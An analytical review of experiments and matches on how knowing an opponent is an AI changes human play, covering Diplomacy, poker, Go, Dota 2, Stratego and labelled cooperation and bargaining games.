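Blinding is therefore reasonable for the claim that Cicero plays as well as a good human under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues also describe Cicero as "effective at cooperating with humans", but the evidence for this is narrower because it comes from people who had not been told that Cicero was an AI. A declared AI may do worse in bargaining.

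### Should anonymity also protect an agent from exploitation?

Critics have argued that Cicero is exploitable, citing a demonstration video in which one person knowingly plays against six copies of it. One of Cicero's developers replied in an online discussion that this was the wrong test. Cicero was built for games with anonymous players from a large pool, where people don't know which player is a bot or whether there is one. They have to consider that any opponent might retaliate if betrayed. Cicero benefits from this caution even if it never retaliates.

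Cicero's planning assumes that the other players don't know which player is the bot. The program uses a number, λ, for how closely a player sticks to typical human moves instead of choosing the move with the best expected result. When Cicero predicts what others will do, it assumes they think its λ could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.3. It actually chooses its moves with a λ of 0.003, which gives little weight to typical human moves. The developer said that the assumption about λ should change if everyone knew which player was the bot, and that Cicero would then play less predictably and be harder to exploit.

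The objection that the video tested Cicero with the wrong settings is fair. But the claim about the adjusted version is a prediction, and confirming it would take games against informed people. The format is also reasonable. Gray and colleagues, some of whom later worked on Cicero, relied on it themselves when they argued that SearchBot was hard to exploit.

Cicero's protection comes from human players' reputation for holding grudges, and it will weaken if players learn to recognise Cicero or if bots become common in the league. Exploitability could be tested by letting people study Cicero's past games and then play against it in an anonymous league, where they would have to work out which player it was. This test would be fairer than the video and harder than the original league.

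### The 2024 games with warned players

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) came close to running this test in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games and told them beforehand that a computer would be playing. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. During play, people guessed which opponents were AI and marked any message they sent or received that they considered a lie.

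Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 player positions in those games, so it would have won about 14 on average if every player had been equally likely to win. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is good evidence that Cicero was stronger than these opponents even though they had been warned.

These games provide less evidence about shunning. Brown and colleagues worried about six people uniting against one AI, but each of these games included at least three copies of Cicero, and a person who refused to work with any of them had one to three possible allies left.

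Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. Their measure, the F-score, combines the share of accused players who really were Cicero with the share of Ciceros that people caught. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. The final score is weak evidence that people could tell Cicero from a human, because a high F-score is easy to get when most opponents are bots. In a game with three people, each faces two humans and four Ciceros, and would score 0.80 by calling all six opponents bots. The rise during the game may partly reflect a growing willingness to call everyone a bot.

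How people treated Cicero is better evidence that they noticed something:

| | Cicero | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from them that people thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages to them that people admitted were lies | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Suggestions from them that changed people's moves | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages from them to people that led to a broken commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |

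Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% and 0.6% for the second row, but they divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent. People wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so the table gives each count as a share of the messages sent to that kind of player. By this measure, a message to Cicero was still more than twice as likely to be a lie as a message to another person.

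The human players also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken fewer promises than they did. The comparison of broken promises is rough because the program used to detect them was right in only about half the cases it flagged. People's suspicions were generally inaccurate, and they caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other.

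Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, Cicero had lost some of the protection that its developer said anonymity provides. Lee (2024) goes further in the University of Southern California article *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, saying that people lied more once they had recognised Cicero. The published figures don't show this, because they compare messages by recipient, not by whether they were sent before or after recognition.

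The study also does not show that disclosure caused the distrust. Cicero's messages may have been bad enough to cause it on their own. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, told Lee that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage" and does not reflect what it is doing. Separating the two explanations would have required a second group who marked messages in the same way without being told about Cicero.

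The study also casts doubt on how much talking contributed to Cicero's success. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The effect of communication may have been small because Cicero makes poor use of the messages it receives. Against six programs that imitate human players, Brown and colleagues found that Cicero scored 32.0% with dialogue and 13.7% without. The benefit with real people, which neither experiment measured, is probably smaller, because those programs are too easily swayed by a stream of friendly messages.

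Some newer research uses no human players. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a language model plays France against six copies of another model, so the results can't show how people react to an AI. The other players also rate their relationship with the model being tested. If people gave such ratings in both blinded and disclosed games, researchers could see whether disclosure had made the AI lose allies, even in games it won.

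## Announced matches and open challenges

The warned Diplomacy players had other people to watch and negotiate with besides Cicero. In an announced match, strong players face a named AI, often for money, and can look for its habits between games, so their knowledge of how it plays (*k*) grows during the match. Announced matches are therefore a natural way to test whether people can exploit an AI, but only if the players get enough games and the developers don't change the agent during the match.

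### Libratus and its nightly repairs

In January 2017, four professional poker players spent 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino playing against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which the two players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The professionals played 120,000 hands and shared $200,000 according to their results. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, giving one professional the cards that Libratus held against another.

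The professionals compared notes in the evenings and agreed on bet sizes to try. This made sense because Libratus had responses ready for only a limited set of bet sizes and, early in a hand, treated any other bet as the nearest one in that set. But each night a supercomputer worked out responses to some of the new sizes, repairing the three most important gaps each time, according to Sandholm. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, complained that any weakness they found was gone the next day. Libratus used its opponents' bets only to decide which of its own gaps to close, not to look for weaknesses in their play.

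Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 on the same measure.

The professionals almost drew level with Libratus in the first week and then fell far behind. That would be expected if they had found weaknesses that Libratus's nightly repairs then removed, though luck can also produce such swings. Either way, the score measures Libratus together with those repairs. A frozen copy might have done worse after three weeks of study by four professionals.

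Two of the four had played Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, in a similar event in 2015. The professionals finished that event ahead by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin just short of statistical significance.

### What Pluribus's opponents knew

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested their next program, Pluribus, in two formats. In one, five professionals at a time played with a single copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals knew they were testing an AI. The researchers did not tell them which other professionals were taking part, but everyone kept the same alias throughout, so players could track one another's habits.

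The published hand records list the AI as "Pluribus", beside human aliases such as "MrPink". If the players saw the same names on their screens, they knew which seat to study. Even if they didn't, they could learn how each seat played. In the other format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, so they knew that every opponent was the AI.

Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands in the first format, with a standard error of 2.5, and 3.2 in the second, with a standard error of 1.5. It did not adjust its strategy to its opponents.

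These results are good evidence that Pluribus was a strong player, but the professionals had only modest incentives to search for its weaknesses. In the first format, the researchers divided $50,000 among the professionals by performance, and a professional could do well by beating the other humans at the table. Ferguson and Elias could win only by beating the AI, but each received just $2,000, plus another $2,000 for whoever did better.

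Larger incentives are expensive. Provost and colleagues point out that a match must pay top professionals roughly what they could earn at high-stakes tables, and that it must run for weeks because luck affects the results. They propose instead that new agents play a strong fixed program that approximates an equilibrium. This costs less, but it doesn't reveal a kind of mistake that people could exploit.

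Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing a losing action and choosing reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. The second mistake loses nothing against a fixed equilibrium strategy, just as playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing against an opponent who picks at random. They found signs of it in the language models of early 2026. GPT-5.3, the best model they tested, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. In one common situation it re-raised with only its best starting hands, so an observant opponent would know what a re-raise meant. The fixed program does not adapt to such habits, but people who knew what they were playing and had a few thousand hands to study it might well beat these models by more.

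### OpenAI Five against champions and the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, an AI called OpenAI Five played an announced match against OG, the reigning world champions, and won 2–0. The match used 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OG had very little time to learn over two games, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether players could learn to exploit the AI's weaknesses.

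OpenAI tested this more directly a few days later, when it let anyone play the system online for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The system had learned by playing against itself and did not learn from these games. Players could win a place on a public leaderboard but no prize money.

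The 42 losses came against 29 teams, at least 16 of which won exactly once, while one won ten in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance in every game, such a streak would essentially never happen, so this team had found something that worked repeatedly. Players credit characters who can turn invisible and a plan of avoiding large battles while attacking in several places at once.

Something similar happened in 2017 with an earlier OpenAI system that played a one-against-one version of the game. After it beat several leading professionals, OpenAI let people at a tournament play it more than 1,000 times and try to win by any means they liked. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of trick that worked. In one, players repeatedly lured away the computer-controlled soldiers that both sides rely on until the bot's defences fell. Few professionals would do this in a normal game, and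 the bot had presumably seen little of it in training.

The two public events had many more players than the match with OG, but most were far weaker than OG and had little time to prepare. The 99.4% win rate is therefore an average over players who mostly did not know how to beat the system.

### A hole in superhuman Go programs

The clearest case of a strong program with a serious weakness comes from Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo did not change while the adversary played against it and learned from the results.

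The adversary eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary is otherwise weak at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy himself. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play. The strategy also worked against other leading programs. Pelrine knew which program he was playing, could study it for as long as he liked, and had nothing at stake except the experiment.

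Professionals had played and studied these programs for years without reporting this weakness. In any match in this section, a program may therefore have a weakness even if strong players have looked for one and found nothing, because another program that plays enormous numbers of games against a frozen copy of it can try things that no person would think of or have time for.

### Why the average hides the hole

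As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a weakness that few opponents exploit hardly affects an agent's average result. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in 1,000 knows a trick that always beats it. Its overall win rate is about 98.9%. If someone publishes the trick and half the opponents adopt it, the win rate falls to 49.5%, even though the agent is no more exploitable than before.

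Training by self-play has the same problem. The agent meets the strategies that copies of itself use, and strong copies of KataGo gained little from building and surrounding large rings. An agent can also forget how to beat a strategy once its copies stop using it. Straka and colleagues give this as one reason for averaging their Generals.io agent's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, since the average should retain some older skills. They found that the averaged agent was stronger but did not test whether it was less exploitable.

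Looking further ahead during a game only partly protects KataGo from the adversary. KataGo searches possible continuations and uses its network to evaluate them, so if the network rates the ring as safe with high confidence, the search is unlikely to examine the threat. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but still won most games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

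KataGo's developers have since added ring positions to its training, which helps against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, presented at a conference in 2025. One was to train repeatedly against new adversaries, and the other was to replace the network with a different type. They then trained fresh adversaries against each defended program:

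| Defence | Fresh adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 91% |
| Repeated training against adversaries | 81% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples they had seen without learning the general rule. Such blind spots were still an open research problem in March 2026, when Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) discussed preventing them with better training methods.

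Libratus faced an easier version of this problem because its repairs only had to keep up with four people over 20 days, while the defended Go programs had to withstand software that could train until it found a way to beat them.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an announced match. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin started with two extra stones on the board, which gave him a lead of about 18 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, presents the win as a milestone without mentioning the handicap.

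The estimate presumably assumes that both sides then play like a strong program. KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals with the same handicap, and observers thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. He had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

Shin lost the first game badly and then changed his approach. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he opened the second game with a long, well-known sequence that settled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. Before the third game, he said he would avoid fighting and secure territory. He won that game by 11.5 points, even though KataGo opened differently.

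This looks like counter-adaptation, but more to KataGo's general strengths and the handicap than to any particular flaw. Anyone with a large lead over a stronger fighter would try to keep the game quiet. 羊城晚报 also describes how knowing that the opponent is an AI can help the AI. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents assume it has already calculated what follows, so they back away. Someone who thought they were playing a person might have tested the move.

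Shin's prize was a car and 250 million won, which included his match fee. The order of the results in three games proves nothing. If he had the same chance of winning each game and lost one of the three, the loss would come first a third of the time.

### Obscuro and Ataraxos

Two recent matches gave a champion 20 games each, in games where players can't see everything their opponent has.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) tested Obscuro at Fog of War chess. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to, and they win by capturing the king. An opponent who learns a predictable player's habits can guess what is hidden, so Obscuro sometimes chooses at random among up to three good moves.

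The researchers invited the player ranked first on chess.com in August 2024 to play Obscuro in ten fast games a day for two days, with the night between to analyse the first ten. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. The 95% interval for Obscuro's true win rate runs from 56% to 94%, so Obscuro was very probably the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

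Zhang and Sandholm's main account gives one total for both days, although they have published the games. No split of the results by day could settle whether the night of analysis helped. Even if all four human wins had come on the second day, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, 8.7% of the time.

Obscuro also played 117 games against weaker opponents and won 97 of the 100 that the researchers counted. They excluded the other 17 for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who left early or were clearly losing on purpose. Counting all 17 as losses would lower Obscuro's score to 83%, which wouldn't change the conclusion. The deliberate losses do show that people don't always try to win low-stakes games.

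The other match was in Stratego, which DeepMind's DeepNash played in 2022. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much stronger agent, Ataraxos, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the researchers' match archive.

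Niemeijer had better conditions for studying his opponent than the chess player did. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the games took place online over three weeks. Ataraxos used a fixed strategy and Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt, so anything that worked in one game might work again in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, called this a large handicap for the AI.

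The size of the handicap depends on how serious the agent's weaknesses are and how easily people can find them. Ataraxos's second neural network looks like a natural target. According to a description quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it predicts the identity of hidden pieces from how they have moved. Someone who understood those predictions might move a weak piece as if it were strong. Niemeijer's single win suggests that if he tried this, it rarely worked.

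At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it. Its win rate against Niemeijer was lower, but he is a far better player than most challengers, so the difference is not evidence that three weeks of study helped him.

### Do people improve over a series?

If people learn to exploit a fixed agent, their results against it should improve over time. Few matches are long enough to show this, and in some the agent also changed.

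| People and AI | Length | Did the AI change? | People's results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four professionals v Libratus | 120,000 hands | Yes, every night | Almost level in the first week, then far behind |
| Mithraaaa v Generals.io agent | 256 games | No | No reported trend |
| Top-ranked player v Obscuro | 20 games | No change reported | Too few wins to tell |
| Niemeijer v Ataraxos | 20 games | No | Too few wins to tell |
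| Shin v KataGo | 3 games | Not reported | Lost, won, won |
| Pelrine v KataGo bot | 15 games | No | 14 wins, after studying beforehand |

The Generals.io ladder record is the most useful here. With 128 games in each half, a rise of about 15 percentage points in Mithraaaa's win rate would probably have shown up, but a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. Pelrine, by contrast, did his learning before the first game, so a record like his can be a clear case of exploitation even if it shows no improvement.

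A 20-game match is much too short to reliably detect whether a player improves after studying the AI. Suppose a player's true win rate rises from 20% in the first half of a match to 40% in the second. The match would need about 80 games in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

Even a clear improvement would not prove counter-adaptation, because people also get better with practice. They get used to the time limits, the interface and the strain of playing a machine. One way to separate the two would be to have people play another agent of similar strength, B, a few times at the start and end of the series, without letting them study it. If *h* is their win rate, then

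$$\text{counter-adaptation} = (h_{A,\text{late}} - h_{A,\text{early}}) - (h_{B,\text{late}} - h_{B,\text{early}}).$$

General practice should help players about equally against A and B, so any extra improvement against A should come from having studied it. None of the matches above included this comparison. It would also require both agents to stay unchanged, which rules out repairs like those made to Libratus.

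### Who plays, and for what

An announced match usually has one to four opponents, and their results may depend on their styles. Niemeijer may be the best Stratego player in history, but the best player against people isn't necessarily the best at finding a program's mistakes. Pelrine was far below the top Go professionals but did something they had not. The same caution applies to the two Diplomacy experts who tested SearchBot.

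High stakes can help or hurt the human player. Money and reputation give people a reason to prepare, but may also make them too cautious to try the kind of strange play that the attendees used to beat OpenAI's 2017 bot. Only the human feels this pressure. Shin said that the strain grew in the middle of his second game and that he thought for a while he was going to lose. He had planned to win all three games, but after the first he doubted that he could win even one. A player in that state is less likely to risk a game on an experiment.

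Organisers who mainly want to find weaknesses could pay for each new method that beats the AI several times in a row, let people practise in private before any game counts, and allow them to use software to search for ideas. The resulting win rate would give a better lower bound on exploitability than a match against one champion playing for a trophy, but it would no longer describe a normal contest between a person and a machine.

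## Experiments with games in which only the label changes

In the comparisons so far between hidden and disclosed AIs, the opponents, the rules or the agent itself also changed. A label experiment holds these constant. Researchers pair people with a partner in a simple game for money and decide at random whether to call that partner a human or an AI. The partner uses the same strategy in both cases, so any difference between the two groups comes from the label or from chance.

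This is almost the disclosure effect, *D*, but *D* compares people who know they face an AI with people who have been told nothing either way, whereas most label experiments compare the word "AI" with the word "human". The auction run by Ferraz and Houf shows that the choice of comparison can matter. Compared with saying only "an opponent", mentioning "an AI" lowered the median price by 3.2 points, which could easily be chance, while mentioning a human raised it by the 6.7 points reported earlier. Comparing only those two labels would have shown a gap of about ten points, which might have been attributed to people's reaction to AI even though two thirds of it came from the word "human". The two comparisons should be closer on a game ladder, where players assume their opponent is human.

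### Two ways to switch a label

Researchers can tell participants that an AI partner is human, which shows how that particular AI would do if it passed for a person. They can also tell participants that a human partner is an AI. This shows how people respond to the label alone, since a human makes all the partner's moves, but it can't show how any actual AI would score.

Both involve telling participants something false. Ferraz and Houf partly avoided this by telling some participants that their opponent was equally likely to be a human or an AI, then choosing the opponent at random. Every statement was true, and people still faced the same AI under different descriptions. The drawback is that nobody who faced the AI could be told it was certainly human.

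In a long game, a partner with "fixed behaviour" can still act differently under each label. The partner follows the same rules, but if people treat a supposed AI worse, one that responds to their moves will treat them worse in return. The final difference between labels includes both people's first reaction and everything that follows from it. This is the right measure for predicting the AI's score, but it can overstate how prejudiced people are.

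### A bot that did better as a human

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, switched labels in both directions. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, who was either another participant or a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, cautiously forgives lapses and punishes prolonged betrayal. The experimenters told about half of each group the truth and the rest the opposite:

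| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was the bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Averaged over both labels, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a human. The gap grew over time because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with the bot held steady. People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. A bot that passed for human therefore got more cooperation than a real human did, while an openly labelled bot got less. By the last rounds, the openly labelled bot got as much cooperation as humans did, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen.

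In the first round, the label made no significant difference to cooperation. In the second, the odds of cooperation were about 1.6 times higher with a partner labelled human, after controlling for the partner's previous move. People seem to have given bots a similar chance at first, but less credit than humans for the same behaviour afterwards.

The bot's own behavior may account for part of the ten points. S++ keeps an estimate of the payoff it can get, which starts at the level of full cooperation and falls when partners betray it. The estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, and a lower estimate makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

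Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that a bot can disclose that it is a bot or get the most cooperation, but not both. To try to overcome this tradeoff, they told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people seem to do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved much like those who did not get this advice.

The tradeoff is well supported for this bot in 2019. But the bot only chose between two moves, and the people who played it had little everyday experience of capable AI, so the ten-point figure may not apply to current systems.

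### Bargaining with people labelled AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three. People made every decision, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own label, so they couldn't adjust their play to it.

In each round, the group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the round by choosing the same division and holding it for ten seconds. The third player could join them, but a player outside the agreement got nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start and lost value steadily until it was worthless after two minutes. The same three people played ten rounds with the same labels, and one randomly drawn round determined each player's bonus.

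In groups that contained both labels, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less:

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which they joined the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when they joined | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The gap has two parts, since players labelled AI joined fewer agreements and got less from those they did join. Let *p* be how often a player joins and *m* the average earnings when they do, with a bar for the average of the two labels. Then

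$$\text{gap} = \bar{p}\,(m_H - m_A) + \bar{m}\,(p_H - p_A) \approx 0.106 + 0.044 = £0.150.$$

Worse terms account for 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. (The total is slightly below the £0.154 in the table because it weights every round equally instead of every player.) Godazgar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on gender with the same bargaining structure, in which women earned less mostly because the others left them out. Checking only who gets a deal would reveal that problem but miss most of this one. Even when all three players accepted the same division, those labelled Human earned £0.117 more.

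The split describes the results but doesn't fully separate two causes. Players who hold out for good terms risk being excluded, so the two outcomes affect each other.

The difference was already visible in opening offers. Among players who faced one opponent of each kind, those labelled Human offered about 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI, while those labelled AI offered about 3.2 and 2.6. The similarity makes sense because the players labelled AI did not know they carried that label.

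The comparison closest to a disclosure effect changes one player's label and keeps the labels of the other two the same. The AI label cost that player £0.147 a round against two opponents labelled Human, £0.121 against one of each label, and £0.100 against two labelled AI. Groups in which everyone was labelled AI averaged £0.768 per player, slightly less than the £0.805 in groups in which everyone was labelled Human. The label mostly moved money from one player to another, so an AI's score in a group game when its identity is disclosed may depend on how many of the other players are also AIs.

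The gap did not clearly fade over the ten rounds. It shrank by an estimated £0.004 per round, or about £0.04 between the first round and the last, but the 95% interval for that total change runs from a drop of about £0.11 to a rise of about £0.04. The data are therefore compatible with either a stable gap or one that was shrinking substantially.

Describing the AI as someone's representative did not clearly help either. In half of the design, players were told that the "AI" was an independent agent, and in the other half that a person had delegated their decisions to it. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second. The study narrowly failed to rule out a difference that the researchers considered large enough to matter, so delegation might still help a little, but it did not remove the penalty.

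About 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AIs were real, which probably narrowed the measured gap a little. The researchers also excluded 84 people who couldn't correctly identify their opponents' labels at the end, who may have been the ones who paid least attention to the labels. A larger problem is that nearly a third of those who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out, and the published counts don't show whether people with one label left more often.

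The experiment also doesn't show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept a bad deal, which would be a belief about how it plays (*k*), or they may have felt that an AI deserved less, which requires only believing that they were playing an AI (*b*).

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

The cooperation penalty is common but not universal. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls it a recurrent finding but concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. Results vary even among the simplest games. In a prisoner's dilemma reported in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, 2025), 402 people played with partners labelled by gender and as human or AI. They cooperated with supposed humans and supposed AIs at about the same rate, according to *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*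 (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026).

Mutzner and colleagues found no penalty for the AI label in their own experiment, although they had predicted one. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which was labeled on screen as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. People gave 0.4 fewer tokens on average when the bot was labeled as AI, and the 90% interval, from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more, excludes an effect as large as 5 tokens. The interval treats participants as independent even though they played in groups, so it is probably a little too narrow.

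The researchers suggest that the label made no difference because players saw only the group's total after each round, so they couldn't tell who had given what. A simpler explanation is that players couldn't single out the AI, as they could in the bargaining game by offering less to the AI than to the human. Anyone who held back tokens to spite the AI would have hurt the two other people just as much.

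The test was also not very sensitive to the bot's behavior. Some bots gave all their tokens every round and others gave none, but this made no clear difference to what people contributed, so it is unsurprising that they didn't respond to the fourth member's label either.

#### Learning which partner is better

A disclosure effect can change direction as people gain experience. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people in total. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points asked two candidates the same question, then either kept the points or entrusted them to one candidate. The experimenters tripled the entrusted points, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

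In the first experiment, which hid which players were bots, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4, but selectors chose the two about equally often. The bots wrote much longer messages, so selectors could have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one by always picking the longer message. They expected similar returns from both because they partly attributed the bots' generosity to humans and the humans' selfishness to bots.

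In the second experiment, everyone was told that some candidates might be bots, and a random half of the groups also saw icons identifying them. With the icons, selectors at first avoided the bots, choosing them in 36% of the first two rounds and humans in 53%. In the second half of the game, they chose bots in 54% of rounds and humans in 39%. Even in the first rounds, selectors did not expect bots to return less money, so their early avoidance looks like a reaction purely to the label, which experience then outweighed.

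Jiang and colleagues repeated this with 18 rounds instead of 10 and got the same reversal. But in the longer game, selectors eventually favoured the bots even without icons, by 50% to 41%. Disclosure probably sped up the learning, but people could learn without it.

Ten rounds were enough here, although 50 rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove the prejudice that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found. In their experiment, each person had only one partner and couldn't compare bots with humans. Selectors here saw both kinds of candidate throughout, and the bots returned two thirds more than the humans did. In the bargaining experiment, participants had no such difference to discover, because the supposed AIs were people who bargained like everyone else.

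Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports research in which people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure. If that holds more widely, opt-in blinding could avoid most of this penalty while participants remain unsure, without anyone claiming that the AI is human.

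#### Agents that act fairly

An AI's behavior can matter as much as its label. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they faced humans or machines. Of the three types of language-model agent, "selfish" ones looked after themselves, "cooperative" ones tried to help their partner, and "fair" ones balanced both interests with a slight preference for their own.

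Only the fair agents, which broke about 10% of their agreements, got as much cooperation as humans did. The cooperative agents kept every promise but got less, perhaps because some people saw a partner who would never retaliate as an easy target.

However, people broke a larger share of their agreements with fair agents (57%) than with humans (45%). The fair agents seem to have made up for this by reaching more agreements.

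These comparisons vary the agent's behaviour and hold disclosure constant, whereas a label experiment does the reverse. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that didn't reveal what the partners were, and their main results stayed the same. Fair agents therefore do well with or without disclosure, but disclosure may still have reduced how well they did.

#### Conversation with GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* also found no penalty once people could talk to the AI. Its 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round there was an 80% chance that the game would continue, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Three groups played GPT-5.2, and a fourth played other people:

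| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | About 8 points lower than with GPT-5.2 |

The evidence that talking had an effect is convincing, because the first three groups all knowingly played against the same AI. One conversation was enough, probably because GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely betrayed anyone first, which left little to renegotiate.

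The comparison with human partners is much weaker evidence about the label's effect because the partner's play also changed. The last group also played in a different laboratory from the other two groups that could chat, and had 40 seconds to talk before each round instead of 120. GPT-5.2's unusually cooperative play could have masked a real penalty for the AI label. Participants did cooperate more with the AI in the first round of each game, before seeing any moves, but they had already talked to it by then.

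The study also had no group that played humans without chat, so its results don't show whether conversation removed a penalty or whether these students would never have shown one. To find out, the researchers could have GPT-5.2 play both groups and tell only one group what it was playing against.

### Reasoning, risk and effort in competition

Most of these games reward cooperation, so people can lower an AI's score by cooperating less with it. In a contest with one winner, everyone is already trying to beat the opponent, but the label can still change what people expect, how much they risk and how hard they try.

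The best-known evidence on reasoning comes from Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game, where students chose lower numbers against language models. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, describes this as a shift towards equilibrium play, which in that game means choosing zero. The reasons the students gave for choosing zero were about the models, so the label seems to have changed their view of the opponent more than their own depth of thought. The result therefore doesn't show that people think harder when they face an AI.

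The auction by Ferraz and Houf is more informative about risk. Suppose the prize is 100 points, the leading bid is 100 and yours is 95. If you give up, you still pay your 95 points, but if you bid 105 and win, you lose only 5. Your opponent then faces the same choice, and you can both end up paying far more than the prize. The label "trained to play optimally" made people less willing to take this risk.

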